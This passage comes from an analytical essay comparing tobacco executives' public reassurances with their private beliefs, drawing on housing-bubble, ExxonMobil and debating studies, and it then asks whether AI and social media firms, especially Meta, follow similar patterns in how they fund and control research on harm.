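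The fraud verdict did not depend on these answers. Kessler excluded six alleged acts of racketeering, all of them testimony to Congress, because American law gives special protection to attempts to influence legislation. The D.C. Circuit found enough other acts that it did not need to decide whether she was right.

### Signs of real belief

An executive's own smoking is weak evidence that he thought cigarettes were safe. Geoffrey Bible, who ran Philip Morris in the 1990s, smoked, but so did millions of people who believed that cigarettes were deadly. In the 1985 survey that the industry liked to quote, smokers themselves rated the danger of lung cancer very high. An executive may have been as dependent on nicotine as his customers were.

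The seven men who testified in 1994 also said they would rather their own children did not smoke. This suggests they thought smoking carried some risk, although a parent might also object to the expense or the smell. Interviews that executives gave after retiring are less useful, because their former companies still faced lawsuits.

Private statements that favoured cigarettes are better evidence of belief, since people had less reason to pretend in private. In a 1967 letter, G.F. Todd wrote that British manufacturers rejected what their own senior scientists accepted. He may have been describing the manufacturers' official position rather than their opinions. But he was writing to an insider about an awkward disagreement, and if the manufacturers had privately agreed with the scientists, it would have been simpler to say so.

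Other private papers suggest that people in the industry believed what suited them. In 1970 Wakeham wrote that the industry was interested in evidence it believed would contradict the claim that smoking caused disease. In his 1962 memo, Alan Rodgman had criticised a similar double standard in people who blamed air pollution for lung cancer. A liar would also use this double standard in public, but someone who uses it among colleagues, with no audience to persuade, has probably deceived himself as well.

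Some private papers suggest that the executives did not believe what they said. The Department of Justice quotes a British American Tobacco document about the companies' international committee, which grew out of the secret meeting at Shockerwick House. The document describes the committee's aim as "defensive research aimed at throwing up a smoke screen" and as throwing doubt on findings "which show smoke causes diseases". The word "show" suggests that the writer accepted the findings, since someone who doubted them would more naturally have written "claim" or "suggest".

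### Companies, people and periods

We can be more confident that at least one executive lied than that any particular executive did. Suppose twenty senior people had publicly denied the dangers, and each had an 80% chance of being sincere. If their beliefs were independent, the chance that all twenty were sincere would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. We could then be almost certain that at least one had lied, even though each of them was probably sincere. Real colleagues read the same reports and influence each other, so we would be less certain that any of them had lied. Still, the evidence may be strong enough to condemn a company without being strong enough to condemn any particular person in it.

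The government sued companies and trade bodies, so no executive was on trial. The courts found that the companies had committed intentional fraud, and the gap between their internal and public statements is well documented. The strongest case against an individual is the one against Cullman over smoking in pregnancy, because he made a specific public denial after a specific briefing. The evidence against Wakeham and Kloepfer shows that they were evasive or careless about the truth, but shows less clearly what they believed. Bowling may have meant what he said in 1973.

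Whether executives believed what they said depends as much on the date as on the person. Before 1964 an executive could read his own chemists' reports and still find respectable scientists outside the industry who thought the case against smoking was unproven. From then until the mid-1980s, it is hard to see how a chief executive or head of research could have looked at the evidence on lung cancer with an open mind and remained unconvinced. Some probably knew they were misleading people, and others had avoided looking at the evidence or had talked themselves out of believing it. Executives who denied that smoking was addictive could more easily have been sincere, even in 1994, because they could believe in a narrow definition of addiction while knowing how hard it was to quit.

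The executives were most plausibly sincere in their doubts about secondhand smoke. According to Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants, the Surgeon General wrote privately in 1986 that the existing evidence could still support a statement that the data did not show a health hazard. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the finding of fraud, partly because of what the companies had learned earlier. In 1980 a Philip Morris scientist reviewed a paper reporting that secondhand smoke damaged non-smokers' airways, and found "little to criticize". Two years later, a laboratory sponsored by the company found that the smoke drifting from a cigarette was more irritating or toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. Reynolds objected that the Surgeon General had known about the toxicity of this smoke for years and had not found a link to disease until 1986. That is a fair reply on lung cancer, because toxic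 smoke may be too dilute to cause it, but it is a poor defence of telling the public that there was no sign of any harm when Philip Morris's own reviewer had just read a good study that found some.

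## How can an outsider tell strategic doubt from sincere optimism?

The American courts had millions of pages of company papers and nine months of testimony, and they could still only infer what cigarette executives believed. Most people who hear a company's reassurance have much less evidence. They can't conclude that speakers are lying just because they profit from being believed, since people often believe what it is in their interest to believe, and some lose their own money as a result.

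### Mortgage bankers and their own homes

House prices in twenty large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks had fed the boom by packaging home loans into securities and selling them to investors. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people in the business called these securities garbage, and many observers concluded that the bankers had seen the crash coming and kept selling.

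*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether bankers' optimism about housing was sincere by examining what they did with their own homes. A banker has reason to praise mortgages at work, but he gains nothing by overpaying for his own house. The researchers took names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in January 2006, and traced 400 mid-level managers through public property records.

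They compared the managers with two groups who had no inside knowledge of mortgages. One was 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders but worked for similar firms and had also done well in the boom. The other was 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not practise real estate law. A manager who expected a crash could have sold a home or, more easily, put off buying another one.

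| In 2005, per 100 homeowners | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Extra homes bought, or moves to a more expensive home | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The managers sold less and bought more than the analysts and lawyers. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the difference in buying was statistically significant against the analysts but not against the lawyers. Between 2000 and 2010, the managers' returns from trading homes, measured against keeping the homes they started with, were 2.7 percentage points lower than the analysts'. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse than those who bought them, and managers at the firms that fared worst in the crisis did worse than those at the firms that fared best.

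The managers did sell slightly more homes in 2007 and 2008, but mainly after losing their jobs. Large bonuses may explain why they bought homes, but someone who expected a crash would have known that the bonuses would stop. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the managers spent more cautiously relative to their incomes, though the income figures were rough.

The managers were probably not subprime borrowers, so their purchases don't show what they thought of the riskiest loans. A trader could think that a bundle of loans was bad and still expect house prices to keep rising across the country. Some managers may also have protected themselves with investments that don't appear in the property records. And a few could have known better without changing the average much.

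The purchases also don't show that the managers' optimism was reasonable. In a preliminary draft of the paper, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers had done better with their own homes than the managers had, though the published version leaves the lawyers out. This result suggests that people who knew about housing but didn't sell mortgage securities saw the danger more clearly. Still, most of the managers seem to have believed in the housing market. In 2005 they had no evidence like the Surgeon General's report to show they were wrong, so their position was closer to that of a cigarette executive in 1953 than in 1975.

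### How people come to believe what suits them

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how a whole organisation can ignore bad news without anyone lying. Everyone in the organisation receives the same warning and can either accept it or explain it away. Explaining it away leads to bad decisions but lets people look forward to the future in the meantime. How tempted each person is to do so depends on what their colleagues do.

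Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. If a project is sound, each member of the team gains 10 points. If it is unsound and everyone continues, each loses 10. A fifth of each member's result depends on her own decision, and the rest on her colleagues'. A warning arrives that the project is unsound, and one member decides how to interpret it.

| | Colleagues heed the warning | Colleagues ignore it |
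|---|---|---|
| Her result if she heeds it | 0 | −8 |
| Her result if she ignores it | −2 | −10 |
| Real cost of ignoring it | 2 | 2 |
| What she expects if she heeds it | 0 | −8 |
| What she expects if she ignores it | +10 | +10 |
| Comfort gained by ignoring it | 10 | 18 |

Suppose each point of comfort is worth 0.15 of a real point to her. If her colleagues heed the warning, the comfort of ignoring it is worth 1.5 points, less than the 2 points she would lose by ignoring it, so she heeds it too. If they ignore it, the comfort is worth 2.7 points, so she ignores it too. The same people could therefore form a realistic team or a deluded one. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". A manager's decisions usually affect subordinates more than theirs affect the manager, so the model also predicts that subordinates will take their beliefs from their managers.

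In the model, denial spreads only if it harms the people around the person in denial. An employee whose colleagues' denial makes her richer can more easily face the facts. The model therefore fits a bank heading for ruin better than a cigarette company, whose denials helped protect its profits for forty years. A cigarette executive may have deceived himself because few people like to think they sell a deadly product, but the model describes a different mechanism. Bénabou also acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief across a whole firm or market. His evidence about organisations came mostly from case studies and official inquiries, including those into the space shuttle disasters.

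There is better evidence about individuals. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers assigned each debater to a side at random, so any consistent difference in belief between the two sides had to come from the assignment. Debaters had fifteen minutes to prepare, and just before they spoke, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual claims were to be true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, for example, one claim was that more than 35% of British people surveyed thought the Schengen area did their country more harm than good. More accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

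Before the debate, debaters on opposite sides differed by about 7 percentage points in how likely they thought the factual claims were to be true, and by about 6 points in how likely they thought one side was to win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result. After an hour of argument, the gap on factual claims had narrowed to about 5 points and the gap in confidence had widened to about 8. The researchers also asked debaters to divide money between charities, and found no clear difference between the sides before the debate. At two of the competitions, they varied the prize for accuracy between 5 and 50 euros. The larger prize did not clearly reduce either gap, which suggests that the debaters were reporting what they really thought.

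Self-persuasion may also make people better at persuading others. In *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), two of the researchers describe an earlier laboratory experiment. People who learned that they could earn money by convincing others of their ability became more confident in it, and greater confidence made people more convincing. In the competitions, debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores. An employer that promotes its most persuasive spokesmen may therefore end up with people who believe what they say.

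A shift of 7 points is small and won't turn a sceptic into a believer. But it took only fifteen minutes, in people who knew that a coin toss could have put them on the other side. A spokesman may argue the same side for twenty years, and the experiments don't show whether the effect grows with time. They also don't show how much of it would remain in someone who had read the evidence against his employer.

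### Comparing private and public statements

An outsider who gets hold of a company's papers can look for a gap between what the company said in private and what it said in public. The best-known attempt to measure such a gap outside the tobacco industry concerns ExxonMobil, which had answered accusations about climate change by publishing some of its internal papers and inviting people to read them all. In response, Supran and Oreskes read 187 documents for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017) and judged whether each one accepted or doubted that climate change is real and caused by people. The public documents included advertorials (paid advertisements written like newspaper editorials) in The New York Times.

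| Type of document | Number read | Number taking a position | Share of those that accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other reports, speeches and pamphlets | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed only doubt. The 80% figure for internal papers depends on a choice by Supran and Oreskes, who treated doubt that the world was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt that people were the cause as reasonable until 1995. Without that allowance, 11 of the 18 internal papers that took a position were mixed, 3 accepted human-caused warming and 4 doubted it. All but two of the internal papers predate the 1990 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004,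 which means much of the comparison is between different periods.

In 1995 Mobil helped write an industry primer that rejected the arguments of climate contrarians as unconvincing. Two years later it told newspaper readers, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". ExxonMobil's scientists were also publishing papers that contradicted the advertorials. The company wasn't hiding this research, but it was telling newspaper readers something different from what it told scientists.

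Vijay Swarup, a vice-president of ExxonMobil, objected that the study had covered less than 3% of the company's advertorials and had blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies before they merged. Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on global warming. They had since examined 1,448 advertisements and found that the extra material strengthened their conclusion.

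The objection about the merger is better, because what Exxon's scientists wrote in 1982 is not evidence of what Mobil's managers believed in 1997. Supran and Oreskes answered it with a 1983 Mobil report. Its author wrote that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air might warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C, and that public alarm could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. But the author also mentioned "considerable scientific uncertainty", so the report shows that Mobil knew of the concern but not that it shared it. The 1995 primer is stronger evidence. Swarup also cited a critical review by an academic, Kimberly Neuendorf, without disclosing that ExxonMobil had paid for it. The payment is a reason to check the review carefully, but it does not refute it.

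*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared all the available forecasts that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Most forecasts were accurate, and they were at least as good as those of academic and government scientists. In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called this the "nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's claim that its critics had falsely accused it.

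That goes too far as a claim about belief, because nobody in 1985 could know which forecasts would turn out to be right. The agreement between the company's forecasts and those of outsiders at the time matters more. In 1984 an Exxon scientist estimated that doubled carbon dioxide would cause 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming, while leading research institutions estimated 1.5 to 4.5°C. A manager who doubted the outside scientists would have found little support in the company's own forecasts.

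Any large company employs someone who disagrees with its public statements, so a single contrary memo proves little. A contradiction between a memo and a public statement is most informative when both address the same question at the same time and the speaker had read the memo. Finding no contradiction does not show that the company is honest, since its staff may have learned to keep their opinions out of writing.

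### Conduct, research and lawyers

Private conduct can reveal a belief that nobody wrote down. The housing study is a good model because buying a house is expensive, has little to do with impressing customers, and is something other people do too. Without the analysts and lawyers for comparison, the managers' high pay could have explained their purchases. To use the test on cigarette executives, a researcher would need to know whether they quit smoking at the same rate as other executives of their age.

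People also take precautions against dangers they think are unlikely, such as when they insure a house against fire. Similarly, a company may prepare for a law it considers foolish. Supran and Oreskes found 24 ExxonMobil documents, none of them advertorials, about the risk of stranded assets, which are oil and gas reserves a company might not be able to use or sell. Planning for that risk shows that the company took climate policy seriously, but it could have done so while doubting the science.

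Avoiding research is even harder to interpret. Even an executive who thinks cigarettes are safe may reject a study because a bad result would be so costly. Bénabou cites evidence that people also avoid bad news simply because they dread it. Some refuse HIV tests even when the results are anonymous, and in two experiments many people paid not to learn their exact scores for intelligence or looks. So a company that avoids research may be hiding what it knows, or its managers may be afraid to find out. A company can also pass this test by paying for a lot of research that could never show its product to be dangerous.

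Any company that expects lawsuits will have lawyers check its public statements, even if its product is safe. It is more worrying when lawyers decide which experiments scientists may run or which results managers may see, as they sometimes did in the tobacco industry. The lawyers may be worried about how a jury would react to a result they consider meaningless, so an outsider can learn less from their control about what executives believe than about how far to trust the company's science. If lawyers can stop bad results from appearing, the good results are weaker evidence of safety.

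### Standards of proof and changes of mind

A company that demands decisive proof of harm but accepts weak evidence of safety is treating the evidence unfairly. To check for this, an outsider can imagine the same study with the opposite result and ask whether the company would have raised the same objections. Alan Rodgman, the Reynolds chemist, used a version of this test in 1962 on people who blamed air pollution for lung cancer.

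It can be reasonable, though, to ask for more evidence for a surprising claim. A doctor who reads that a common vitamin is deadly should look harder for mistakes than one who reads that it is harmless. The double standard becomes suspicious when the critic keeps it despite a large amount of evidence, or chooses the standard of evidence after seeing the result.

It is also common among people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. In the intelligence experiments that Bénabou describes, people who received news about how they ranked changed their minds less when the news was bad. The difference disappeared when the ranks were random. Mutual fund managers have shown a similar bias with real money, trading more boldly after a good year but no more cautiously after a bad one.

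If a scientist held an opinion before a company paid him, the payment can't have caused it. Fisher argued for randomisation long before he worked for the tobacco industry. But he was already an industry consultant by about the time he first published his doubts about smoking, so he may not have held those doubts before he was paid.

A company can choose people who already agree with it. If it searches among a thousand scientists and hires the ten who doubt that its product is harmful, all ten will pass this test, and the public will hear little from the other 990. Also, someone who changes his mind after joining a company may have done so because of something he learned there. The test is little help with executives, because most of them never recorded an opinion about the product before they began to sell it.

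An outsider can also ask a spokesman what evidence would change his mind. The answer is most useful if he gives it before the evidence exists, so that others can see whether he keeps his word. Someone who wants to keep reassuring the public can name a test that nobody could carry out, such as forcing a thousand teenagers to smoke, or ask for a complete account of how smoking causes disease. But even an honest scientist may be unable to name one decisive result, because the case may rest on many kinds of evidence, as it did for the Surgeon General's committee.

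A person can describe the other side's case without being open to it. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed debate competitors before and after an hour of debate. Afterward, the competitors counted more arguments for the opposing side, but the difference in belief between the two sides hardly changed.

### Combining the signs

None of these tests is decisive, so an outsider has to combine them, using the same arithmetic as the reader of the twenty small studies. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing it if the claim is true divided by the chance if the claim is false. This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false.

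Suppose an observer begins with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company's spokesman does not believe his own reassurance. The observer then learns that the company avoids certain research, that its lawyers vet its experiments, and that it tells employees not to put opinions in writing. A company might do all three because it fears lawsuits. Assume these invented figures:

- The chance that the company fears lawsuits is 80% if the spokesman is insincere and 40% if he is sincere.
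- A company that fears lawsuits shows each sign 90% of the time. A company that doesn't shows each sign 10% of the time.

The chance of seeing any one sign is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the spokesman is insincere, and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 if he is sincere. The likelihood ratio is 0.74 ÷ 0.42, or about 1.76. It would be easy to multiply by 1.76 three times, but that would count the fear of lawsuits three times. The correct method is to work out the chance of seeing all three signs together:

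- If he is insincere: 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.1³ = 0.5834
- If he is sincere: 0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.1³ = 0.2922

The correct ratio is 0.5834 ÷ 0.2922, or about 2.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that he is insincere |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20% |
| One sign | 1.76 | 31% |
| Three signs, wrongly treated as independent | 1.76³ ≈ 5.5 | 58% |
| Three signs, combined correctly | 2.0 | 33% |

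The second and third signs add almost no evidence, because the first already made it likely that the company feared lawsuits. A hundred more signs of the same kind could not raise the ratio above 2, because a company with an insincere spokesman is only twice as likely to fear lawsuits as one with a sincere spokesman.

A private admission can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a friend reports that the spokesman privately admitted the danger. If the chance of such a report is 20% when he is insincere and 1% when he is sincere, whether or not he fears lawsuits, the ratio is 20. The probability that he is insincere then rises from 33% to 91%. Without a report, it falls only to 29%, because most insincere people don't confess to friends who repeat it.

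Many of the signs in the tobacco record could have the same cause. Fear of lawsuits could explain why American Tobacco avoided animal research, why Philip Morris kept papers in Cologne and why Brown & Williamson accepted only half-page summaries. William Farone's account of how Philip Morris executives talked in private is stronger evidence than another example of secrecy would be, because fear of lawsuits does not explain why nobody told him that the science was wrong.

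### What an outsider could have checked in 1965

A reporter in 1965 could have used some of the tests to judge whether the cigarette companies believed their own statements. The Surgeon General's report was a year old by then, and the first large leak of company papers was almost thirty years away.

| Test | Could a reporter use it in 1965? |
|---|---|
| Public-private gap | No, without company papers or a source inside |
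| Private conduct | Barely; smoking executives and new filter brands had other explanations |
| Avoidance of research | Partly, from the subjects that industry-funded scientists published on |
| Different standards of proof | Yes, from the companies' own statements |
| Lawyers' control over science | No |
| Views held before the money | Yes for some scientists, no for most executives |
| Evidence that would change their minds | Yes, by asking |

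The companies and their scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, kept pointing to other possible causes of lung cancer. A reporter could easily have found the double standard by asking Little which of those causes met the standard of proof he applied to cigarettes.

The reporter could also have asked any company which of the committee's five criteria the evidence failed to meet, and what new result would settle the matter. If the spokesman asked for the full mechanism, the reporter could have asked why smokers should wait for it. Anyone could have found Fisher's link with the British manufacturers in the parliamentary record.

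These questions could have exposed bad reasoning but not a lie. Lewis Robbins, the government official who insisted on experimental proof, would also have done badly on the question about evidence, though he wasn't selling cigarettes. The reporter would have had good reason to distrust the companies' argument, but only weak grounds for accusing any particular executive of not believing it.

### When it matters whether the speaker believes it

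Motivated belief is hard to detect because the person does believe what he says, so only tests of whether he reasoned fairly can expose it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an executive knows his reassurance is false, a 40% chance that he has talked himself into it and a 40% chance that he has weighed the evidence fairly. Suppose also that he would apply a double standard to the evidence 80% of the time if he were lying or self-deceived, and 20% of the time if he were fair. He would bet his own savings on the reassurance 20% of the time if he were lying, and 80% of the time otherwise.

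| What the observer learns | Lying | Self-deceived | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| He uses a double standard | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| He bets his savings | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| He does both | 9% | 73% | 18% |

The double standard is evidence that an executive isn't being fair, but it doesn't show whether he is lying or has deceived himself. The bet does show that, though not whether he reasoned well. The mortgage managers passed something like the bet test when they bought houses in 2005, and their confidence was still a bad guide to house prices. The table simplifies by treating the two signs as independent for each kind of executive.

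The difference between lying and self-deception matters for blame. An executive who has deceived himself doesn't know that he is misleading people, though he may still deserve blame for avoiding evidence that he had a duty to consider. The difference also matters for fraud, which requires an intent to deceive or at least reckless indifference to the truth.

The remedies differ too. The threat of punishment may deter a liar, but someone who believes he is telling the truth has no reason to think it applies to him. Opening the files will expose a liar who wrote down what he knew, but may reveal little about someone who managed not to know it. Paying people to be right may not be enough either. A tenfold increase in the prize for accuracy did not clearly make the debaters less biased, and Cheng and colleagues warned that changing bankers' pay might not prevent another crisis. Independent testing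 works in both cases because it doesn't depend on what executives believe.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a reassurance needs to know whether the speaker would have said something different if the danger were real. The speaker's sincerity matters much less. Suppose a company would call its product safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. Its reassurance multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.1, which raises a listener's estimate that the product is safe from 50% to about 52%. If an independent laboratory would call the product safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 10% of the time if it were dangerous, its reassurance would raise the same estimate from 50% to 90%. The company's figures would be the same whether its spokesman was lying, had never asked himself if the product was safe, or believed it was safe regardless of the evidence. A smoker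 in 1965 couldn't tell which of these was true, but he could see that ten years of new evidence had hardly changed what the companies said.

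## What does the tobacco case predict about AI firms, and does their handling of harm to users fit?

The tobacco record suggests what a company with a harmful product is likely to do. Outsiders can check whether AI firms do some of the same things, even without knowing what their executives believe.

Most of the evidence so far comes from lawsuits over social media. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses AI to choose what people see there and also builds large AI models. Lawsuits over chatbots are newer, and courts have established fewer of the facts.

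### Five predictions

| Prediction | Basis in the tobacco record | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company learns of a harm before outsiders do | Philip Morris's tests of how people smoked weaker cigarettes | Outsiders find the harm first, or the company promptly publishes what it finds |
| Once lawsuits threaten, its lawyers restrict research | American Tobacco's 1965 paper against starting animal research | Its scientists keep studying the harm, and managers see the results |
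| It pays outside scientists for work that draws attention away from the harm | The Council for Tobacco Research's grants for basic biology | It pays for direct tests of the harm and lets the scientists publish |
| It answers evidence of harm by asking for more research | The Tobacco Institute's 1979 press release | It accepts the harm once independent reviewers do |
| Damaging papers come out through leaks, defectors and court orders | Merrell Williams, Liggett and the Minnesota case | It publishes damaging results unprompted |

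The first prediction should apply only to things that the firm alone measures. The cigarette companies were ahead of outsiders on things that only they were measuring, such as how much smoke people drew from a low-tar cigarette, but not on whether smoking causes lung cancer. An AI firm should therefore be ahead on whatever its own logs and user surveys record, but not on national suicide rates.

A company can also match several of these predictions without deceiving anyone. Any firm that fears lawsuits will involve lawyers in its research, and few firms publish embarrassing papers unprompted. A prediction that clearly fails is therefore more informative than one that holds.

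### Money for outside research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021, first circulated in 2020), Abdalla and Abdalla compared how tobacco and technology companies funded university research. They identified four things cigarette companies gained from this funding: a responsible image, influence over universities, influence over what individual scientists studied, and contact with sympathetic academics who could be useful later. They then looked for the same pattern at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other technology companies.

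Much of their evidence concerned sponsorship. At least two of these companies had been top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, every year since 2015. From 2015 to 2019, every NeurIPS workshop on ethics but one had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

The workshop figure is less striking than it sounds. If 40% of the people qualified to run such a workshop had recent ties to these companies, and each workshop had five organisers picked without regard to those ties, the chance that at least one had ties would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

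Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that they could not prove intent, since outsiders learned of the tobacco companies' intent only through litigation. They argued that industry money biases research whatever the funder intends, which fits Holman and Bruner's model of selective funding. They pointed out that Google had made a similar argument when it questioned critical research because its competitor Oracle had funded the group behind it.

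Their figures show who paid, but the third prediction is about how the money affected what researchers studied. Testing it would require comparing the subjects that funded and unfunded researchers choose. The sponsored workshops were at least about ethics and fairness, whereas most of the tobacco council's grants had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. Company money could still have led researchers to focus on the milder harms of AI.

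The policy scholar Geoff Mulgan argues in *The AI distraction playbook* (2026) that such funding is meant to distract. He says companies set up university centres on ethics but never on governance, and so occupy bright people who might otherwise work on enforceable rules. This is hard to test, because he also counts work on the safety of AI models as a distraction when it takes the place of legislation. By that standard, a company that paid for good safety research would look as if it were trying to distract people unless it also supported new laws.

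### Calls for more evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines the argument in the fourth prediction. It describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Each time, companies cast doubt on the danger and said there wasn't yet enough evidence to act.

Casper and colleagues printed three quotations and asked readers to guess the subject of each, to show how similar the language is. One came from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed an AI bill in California. The quotations sound alike, but people who sincerely think the evidence is weak also ask for more of it. The 2024 letter also came from legislators, not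 an AI company. Casper and colleagues warn against jumping to conclusions from quotations taken out of context.

Their better argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Much of the evidence about AI comes from companies that new rules would affect, and those companies choose what to disclose. A government that waits for better evidence may wait a long time, so Casper and colleagues conclude that the first rules should produce evidence.

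They also criticised an article in which seventeen researchers argued that far-reaching AI policy should meet a high standard of evidence. The article did not mention that one of the seventeen was a vice-president at Meta and four others had co-founded technology companies. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not name them. Ronald Fisher's 1959 pamphlet on smoking also did not mention his ties to the tobacco industry.

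But the article's lead author, Rishi Bommasani, and two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, went on to help produce *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which used tobacco as an argument for disclosure. California's governor had requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI bill. It observed that AI companies know more than anyone else about their own models, and it recommended protection for whistleblowers, testing by outsiders and a system for reporting harmful incidents. So people who ask for more evidence may, unlike the tobacco companies, want to make companies supply it.

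Bommasani and colleagues said they did not assume AI companies shared tobacco companies' motives, and noted that many AI companies had published safety frameworks. They were less careful about the history, writing that the cigarette companies' own research had confirmed the harm of smoking, although the companies had relied mostly on outside studies for the evidence about people. Anyone could read the case against cigarettes by 1964, but the companies still confused the public. This supports another of the report's conclusions, that disclosure is not enough unless someone independent checks what companies say.

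### One hundred news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh and other universities, offers the broadest comparison. It draws on earlier work about tobacco, oil and drug companies to list 27 ways an industry can bend regulation to its own interests, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of ethics without doing much. The researchers found 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news articles. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco industry.

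The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a private forum where researchers shared news, all about regulation and attempts to influence how it was portrayed. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 forum articles and two of the 75 Reuters stories.

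The labels also involved a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately and picked exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, agreed on at least one pattern for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. That is a reasonable way to develop a new set of categories, but another team might have reached a very different total.

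A sample of news articles can show that journalists have reported a practice, and a good list of such practices helps people recognise them elsewhere. The sample can't show how common a practice is, because most lobbying never makes the news. It also can't show that AI companies behave worse than banks or farmers, because nobody read a matching set of articles about those groups. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

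Most of the 27 patterns concern influence over governments, and only a few concern what companies tell people about harm. The most common justifications in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15). Both arguments are about the burdens of regulation, and a company can make them sincerely while admitting that its product is dangerous. They are therefore quite different from telling smokers that the case against cigarettes is unproven.

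### What Meta's researchers found

Internal papers are better evidence about harm to users. Meta's began to come out in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave a large collection of them to the Wall Street Journal. In one survey, about a third of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said that Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that for eleven other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said that Instagram helped than said that it hurt. Both results rely on girls' own judgments of how Instagram affected them, which may be wrong.

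Lawyers for school districts suing Meta described a more informative study, called Project Mercury, in a court filing that became public in November 2025. By their account, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran the study in 2020 and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Meta then ended the project, and people inside the company attributed the results to hostile press coverage. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect. Another worried that keeping quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies, which had known that cigarettes were bad and kept it to themselves.

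A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. The objection is plausible, since people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and may report that they do. But Meta gave up the chance to test that explanation with a better study. The employee's remark shows that someone at Meta saw the resemblance to tobacco, but not that the managers who ended the project believed the results. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which remarks to quote.

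Meta also wasn't clearly ahead of outside researchers. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, also from 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen users to leave Facebook for four weeks. The users' well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Project Mercury therefore resembles Liggett's mouse experiments, which repeated a published result.

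The prediction about lawyers fits Meta well, though their pressure on research seems to have begun with Haugen's leak. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children who used its virtual-reality products. They said the controls had tightened after the leak. Meta answered that it had approved nearly 180 studies on youth safety and other social questions since the start of 2022. That number shows that research continued, but not whether the lawyers had removed the most awkward questions.

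A month later, a judge in Washington, D.C., refused to let Meta use legal privilege to withhold some communications between its lawyers and researchers. She found that the lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers. Meta called the discussions routine and said nobody had deleted any findings. The judge relied on the exception for crime or fraud, which had also opened the tobacco lawyers' files in Minnesota. Both rulings required only preliminary evidence.

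Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warned in 2021 that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them that it was safer not to do the research. He had an interest in saying so, but fear of lawsuits had similarly discouraged research at some cigarette companies.

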